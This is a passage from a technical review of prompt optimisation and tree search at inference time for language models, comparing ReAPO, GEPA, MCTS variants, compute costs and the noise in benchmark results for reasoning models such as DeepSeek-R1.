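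| Customer support routing | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

On the fifth task, database queries, ReAPO led by 4.1 points.

In Claim History, an agent looks up past insurance claims that the insurer denied for the same reason, and suggests how to appeal. The agent must submit its answer by calling a tool. An early ReAPO revision told it to return the answer as text instead, so some runs ended without an answer the system could score. Every later prompt built on that revision kept the instruction.

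ReAPO could go back to an earlier prompt, but that didn't solve the problem. The instruction was added along with helpful changes, so the new prompts still scored well above the starting prompt and ReAPO didn't abandon them. To fix this, it would have had to return to the starting prompt and try a different first revision, even though a better-scoring prompt was available. A tree search with an exploration bonus can do this, and so can GEPA, because it keeps other candidates.

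When Dumitrescu and colleagues changed the system to force a final tool call, ReAPO's score rose to 94.4, while GEPA scored 89.6. So the rest of ReAPO's prompt was good, and one bad instruction had lowered its score by about 14 points.

A simpler remedy would be to run ReAPO several times and keep the best result. At the average cost on the public benchmarks, three runs would cost less than one GEPA search ($52 compared with $64.5 for all six benchmarks). If a quarter of runs independently made a serious early mistake, all three would do so less than 2% of the time. But in this case the same mistake appeared in several independent runs, so restarting might not have helped. Telling the optimiser how the agent must submit its answer would have been more reliable than restarting or using a tree.

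Revising a single line of prompts showed another weakness on PUPA. Successive ReAPO prompts solved partly different sets of training examples, so a revision could fail on examples that an earlier prompt had solved. A version of GEPA that merges prompts scored 95.3 on this benchmark. An ordinary search tree would keep both the earlier prompt and its revision, but it has no step that combines them.

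Keeping more candidates can also preserve bad ones. In the customer support task, GEPA kept prompts that worked on small groups of examples but did worse on the full set. Both methods returned the starting prompt.

### How large is the noise?

Dumitrescu and colleagues ran each finished prompt five times and reported 95% confidence intervals for the average. The starting prompt averaged 46.7 on the 2025 AIME, with an interval of 44.0 to 49.3. On the product questions, the interval for GEPA's prompt was 65.9 to 78.5, while on HotpotQA the starting prompt's interval was less than two points wide. A three-point lead could therefore be clear on HotpotQA but within the noise on the product questions.

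These intervals cover only the variation between runs of the same prompt. A comparison of search methods also has to allow for the variation between searches, which the *Agent-UCT* experiments measured. Most of the standard deviations were between one and three points. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the 5% significance level requires about 35 searches per method. Five searches per method are too few to tell whether UCT is slightly better or slightly worse than choosing branches at random.

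Larger differences are easier to detect. If HarnessFlow's searches also varied by 1.5 points, three searches per rule would usually be enough to confirm a five-point lead. If they varied by five points, it would take about 16. They may well vary more than searches for HotpotQA workflows, because a single edit to a harness can change so much. At about $0.17 per task, the agent runs in one search on SWE-bench Verified cost roughly $1,400, so comparing two rules with 16 searches each would cost about $45,000, not counting the coding agent that writes the edits.

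The evidence for MCTS over greedy or beam search is therefore weaker than the five-point leads for PromptAgent and HarnessFlow suggest. For an ordinary prompt, ReAPO's results support using the budget first for detailed error feedback and then, if enough remains, for a second or third independent run. Returning to earlier candidates is more likely to be worth the compute when early choices are hard to reverse, as in a harness whose later parts depend on the first few edits.

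## Is outside tree search still useful for models that reason at length?

In 2023, Tree of Thoughts and RAP let language models drop a bad line of reasoning and return to an earlier step. Reasoning models now do much of this without an outside search. They write thousands of tokens before answering, trying an approach, finding an error and starting again. Outside tree search therefore has a stronger baseline to beat than the single chain of thought in the early papers. Its tokens could instead be used for a longer trace or several independent ones.

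### Search inside a single trace

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how training produced this behaviour. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, started with a model trained only to predict text and had it write 16 answers to each question. The training rewarded correct final answers in the required format, however the model reached them, and included no examples of backtracking. As training went on, the traces grew longer, the word "wait" became more common, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

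The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, reasons for longer on harder problems. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A majority vote over sixteen GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though sixteen answers take about 11,400 tokens, more than the average R1 trace. DeepSeek says this is because independent answers can't build on one another. The two models also had very different training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from backtracking.

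A program can also steer the search inside a trace. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) reports that when two small reasoning models began a step with "Wait", they reconsidered earlier work more than 90% of the time. The paper's method chooses the opening word at each decision point, which influences whether the model reflects or continues.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt at MCTS

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo's approach. It prompted the language model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a program could treat each step as a node. MCTS then searched for answers to training questions, guided by a value model DeepSeek had already trained. DeepSeek trained both models on the results and repeated the cycle.

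One obstacle was the number of possible traces. A Go game of 150 moves with 250 options per move has about 10^360 possible sequences. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a trace of 8,793 tokens has about 10^44,000. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and searching by step instead of by token helps, but the model still has no list of legal steps to choose from, as a Go player does. DeepSeek limited how many times the search could extend each node, but the search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions.

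DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough for each round of training to improve on the last. The value model guides every step of the search, and the search produces the data for the next round. If the value model scores steps inaccurately, the new data is little better than the old.

This experiment tested MCTS as a way to train a model, not as a way to help a finished reasoning model answer questions. *DeepSeek-R1* says that MCTS can improve answers when paired with a pre-trained value model, and suggests that it could complement R1's long traces. The paper gives no scores for the MCTS experiment and warns against concluding that the approach can't work. rStar-Math, also from January 2025, ran a similar cycle successfully on mathematics with small models.

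R1's results on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, leave little room for better selection. R1 averaged 79.8% with one trace and 86.7% with a majority vote, and at least one of 64 traces was right on 90.0% of the problems. Perfect selection among those traces would therefore solve only one more problem than the majority vote. To help much on this test, an outside tree would have to find answers that all 64 independent traces had missed.

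### What one question costs

To compare such methods, Wei and colleagues propose adding up the computation for each question:

cost ≈ 2 × P(policy) × T(policy) + 2 × P(evaluator) × T(evaluator) + C(verify)

The policy is the model that writes the reasoning, and the evaluator is the model that scores it. P is a model's number of weights, and T is the number of tokens it processes. The factor of 2 appears because each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token. C(verify) is the compute used for exact checks, such as running unit tests. The formula is approximate, partly because it leaves out the extra computation that long texts require.

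Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model writes the reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores it, and there are no exact checks. A short answer has 1,000 tokens and a long trace has 16,000. MCTS over steps writes 160 steps of 100 tokens each, two at a time, and the reward model reads an average of 600 tokens of question and path per step. In the last two rows, the reward model reads every long trace in full. The reasoning model writes 100 tokens per second, and scoring takes 0.1 seconds per round.

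| Method | Tokens written | Policy cost | Evaluator cost | Total (quadrillion operations) | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long trace | 16,000 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 160 seconds |
| Best of 16 short answers | 16,000 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 10 seconds |
| MCTS over steps | 16,000 | 1.02 | 1.34 | 2.37 | 88 seconds |
| Best of 16 long traces | 256,000 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 160 seconds |
| MCTS over 16 long traces | 256,000 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 20.0 | 43 minutes |

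The first three methods generate the same number of tokens, but MCTS takes more than twice as much computation as the long trace because the reward model reprocesses the path at every step. These figures also depend on the server storing the text it has already processed. If the policy had to process the path again in every round, the MCTS total would be about 4.9.

The waiting times differ even more, because each round of MCTS has to wait for the latest scores. Each round takes about a second when the nodes are short steps, but almost three minutes when they are whole reasoning traces, so 16 rounds with whole traces take 43 minutes.

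A search can run several branches at once, but they would all start from the same scores and tend to reach the same node. The program can prevent this by temporarily lowering the value of any branch already in progress, but its choices are then based on incomplete information. A provider can use the idle time on its chips to serve other customers, so the delay mainly affects the user. Wei and colleagues list limited parallelism as one of the main obstacles to tree search, partly because it also slows training on search results.

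### Easy questions and longer traces

Extra computation does little for questions a model already answers well. Wei and colleagues warn of "overthinking", where a strong model reasons at length about a simple question with almost no benefit. R1 uses fewer than 100 reasoning tokens on a question like 1 + 1. But an outside search with a fixed number of rollouts runs all of them even on easy questions.

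One remedy is to search only when the model seems unsure. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly on 80% of questions and a 50% chance on the rest. The program draws two traces, stops if their answers agree, and otherwise draws 14 more. If wrong answers rarely match, it draws about 4.5 traces per question on average instead of 16. It will still miss cases where the model makes the same mistake twice.

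*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that majority voting and having the model reflect on its answer could both use computation more effectively than letting the model reason for longer, and give more accurate results. Neither method needs a tree, so an outside search should have to beat them as well as a single long trace.

### Two ways to waste a token budget

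In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two tree searches with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. They used Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which don't reason at length. One search, DPTS, is a form of MCTS. The other, SSDP, saves tokens by merging steps that seem to mean the same thing.

DPTS often ran out of tokens before it finished a single answer. On MATH-500 with the 8-billion-parameter model, it answered only 26.0% of problems at the lowest token limit and 68.8% at the highest, because it spread its tokens over many branches before it had useful scores. These figures slightly overstate what DPTS can do within each limit, since the program checked the limit only after each batch of steps. At the 3,000-token setting, DPTS used about 4,000 tokens on average.

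SSDP found answers sooner but then stopped improving. It used about 2,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500 whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. When it merges two steps, it permanently discards the unexplored continuations of one of them, so it can run out of steps to explore. With the smaller model, this happened on 1,308 of 1,319 grade-school problems, and accuracy was about 24%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents different ideas in more similar ways, so the same similarity threshold merges steps that should stay separate.

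The SSDP tests did not compare the method with a single chain of thought or a majority vote. With the larger model, SSDP solved 56.6% of the grade-school problems. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the slightly older Llama 3 8B solved 74.5% of the same collection with one chain of thought. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, but the gap is large enough to doubt that SSDP helped at all.

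### Fitting the search to the budget

A search can avoid both problems if it takes account of how many tokens are left. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, did this with a method called BG-MCTS. It tracks the share of the budget that remains:

ρ = 1 − tokens used / token budget

BG-MCTS multiplies the exploration bonus by ρ, the fraction of the token budget remaining, so the bonus shrinks as tokens are used. Suppose branch A has an average score of 0.70 and a full bonus of 0.30, while branch B has an average of 0.60 and a full bonus of 0.50. At the start, B leads by 1.10 to 1.00. When a quarter of the budget remains, A leads by 0.775 to 0.725. As the budget runs down, BG-MCTS also gives unfinished work a larger bonus for depth and opens new branches less readily. The search therefore explores widely at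 first and later concentrates on finishing its best lines of reasoning.

Miyamoto and colleagues gave every method the same limits of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens. Repeated sampling here is best-of-N with the reward model's scores. These are average accuracies over the three limits, in per cent, on the hardest MATH-500 problems and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME:

| Model | MATH-500: repeated sampling | MATH-500: MCTS | MATH-500: BG-MCTS | AIME: repeated sampling | AIME: MCTS | AIME: BG-MCTS |
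|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 | 39.0 | **43.4** | 4.8 | 6.7 | **8.7** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.6 | 64.5 | **69.1** | 16.7 | 16.3 | **17.6** |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.5 | 75.8 | **79.8** | 28.5 | 27.8 | **31.1** |

Ordinary MCTS did worse than repeated sampling in five of the six comparisons. BG-MCTS did better in all six, but its lead on AIME was always fewer than three problems out of 60. It is also unclear how much each part of BG-MCTS contributes. When Miyamoto and colleagues removed the bonus for depth, Llama's score on MATH-500 at the largest budget rose from 44.3% to 48.5%.

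The budget covers only the tokens that the main model writes. The reward model has 7 billion weights, almost as many as the two smaller models, and tree search calls it at every step. BG-MCTS might lose its lead over repeated sampling if the budget covered all computation.

Miyamoto and colleagues also report good results on 120 physics questions, but in that test the search scored each unfinished solution by completing it five times and comparing the resulting answers with the correct one, which a real user wouldn't have.

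The BG-MCTS tests used Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode off, because reasoning would have used up much of the token budget. A limit of 10,000 tokens is enough for about one average R1 trace, with nothing left for a tree. The best BG-MCTS result on AIME with this model was 35.0%. Another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek trained on R1's output, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 with one trace per problem. The models and problems differ, and the longer traces may have used more tokens. Still, training a model to reason at length appears to have helped far more than adding a tree to one that doesn't.

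### How far ahead a reasoning trace looks

A long trace can describe many future possibilities without the model making good use of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row on a board with four rows and nine columns. They held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves it mentioned, and its trees closely matched trees made by people.

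The models looked ahead 1.8 moves on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 moves for human players, although it inferred their trees from their play instead of from written reasoning. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After accounting for that, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often they won.

Chen and colleagues then tested which parts of the tree best predicted the model's choice. Suppose move X leads to a position worth 0.8, but the opponent's best reply lowers that to 0.2. Move Y leads to a position worth 0.6, and the best reply lowers it to 0.5. A player who uses the whole tree chooses Y, while a player who judges only the next position chooses X. The short-sighted rule better predicted the moves of every language model tested. When only one rule predicted the move correctly, it was the short-sighted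 rule 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times.

They also deleted parts of the traces from three models and asked for a new move. Removing the discussion of the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no difference. But the restored paragraphs may have contained conclusions the model reached using the deeper analysis, so this doesn't prove that looking ahead was useless when the model first wrote the trace.

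An outside search could address this weakness because its backup step uses arithmetic to carry the value of a later position back to the first move. That would help only if the model can judge later positions accurately. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may ignore deep analysis because their predictions become less reliable the further ahead they look. If so, passing those values back would add errors. The researchers did not test an outside search, and a board game with an opponent may be a poor guide to how models use their traces in mathematics or programming.

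### Choosing between a new answer and a revision

The best results for outside tree search with reasoning models come from methods that treat each model call as one complete attempt. AB-MCTS (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, *Wider or Deeper?*, 2025) builds a tree of full answers and can either generate a new answer or revise an existing one using feedback such as failed tests. Standard MCTS fixes the number of children per node in advance. Misaki and colleagues argue that this makes poor use of the variety in a language model's answers, since sampling more answers to the same prompt often helps.

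AB-MCTS therefore gives every node the extra option of generating another child. It chooses between options by Thompson sampling, which means that it keeps a probability distribution for each option's possible score, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. Suppose a revision has an expected score of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a new answer has an expected score of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If both distributions are normal, the program tries the new answer about 31% of the time. As scores come in, the distributions narrow and the choice becomes less random.

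Misaki and colleagues found that AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling and standard MCTS on programming and machine-learning tasks with the same number of calls. They used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which reasons at length. This advantage depends on good feedback and a large budget. When Miyamoto and colleagues tested AB-MCTS with at most 30,000 tokens and only reward-model scores as feedback, it mostly did worse than repeated sampling.

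Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires inferring a rule from a few examples. The model wrote each rule as a Python program, and the search scored the program by how many of the examples it reproduced. With up to 250 calls per puzzle, repeated sampling found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles and AB-MCTS for 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles. The gap became clearer after about 50 calls.

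Sakana AI then let the search choose among o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek-R1 for each call. The search favoured whichever model was doing best on the current puzzle, and the success rate rose to just over 30%. In one case, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program and the other two models used it to find the correct one. A longer trace from a single model can't draw on other models in this way, though asking three different models would probably help even without a tree.

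These figures count a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 programs was right. When Sakana AI used a simple rule to pick two final answers, the three-model system solved 19.2% of the puzzles. A wrong program can fit all the examples in a puzzle, just as it can pass a set of unit tests.

### When answers are cheap to check

Route planning and scheduling suit outside search because a program can quickly reject invalid moves and measure how good a finished plan is. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) adapts MCTS to such tasks. A program removes invalid moves and merges differently worded steps only if they stand for exactly the same move. SSDP also merges steps that just look similar, so it can discard a good idea by mistake.

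Cheap checks don't make large problems easy, however. Astorga and colleagues prove that

chance of finding the best solution ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N

where N is the effective number of candidates for the best solution and I is the information, in bits, that the search has gained about which one it is. With about a million candidates and 9 bits of information, the chance is at most 50%. With a trillion candidates it is at most 25%, and the search would need 19 bits to bring the limit back to 50%. A single pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit. As problems grow, a search therefore needs either many more checks or a model that can learn more from each one. Astorga and colleagues use the plans that their search finds to train the model, so that it makes better choices with less searching.

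### Few tests at equal cost

Few tests give a current reasoning model the same number of tokens with and without an outside tree. Miyamoto and colleagues matched output tokens but turned reasoning off. Sakana AI used reasoning models but matched the number of calls, and a call that revises an earlier program may use a different number of tokens than one that writes a new program. The later version of MCTS-OPS ran on GPT-5, but its full search used almost five times as many tokens as the plain model.

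In the closest comparison, SWE-Replay with Gemini 3 Pro matched ten independent attempts at 17% lower cost. But SWE-Replay isn't MCTS, so the saving came only from reusing earlier work.
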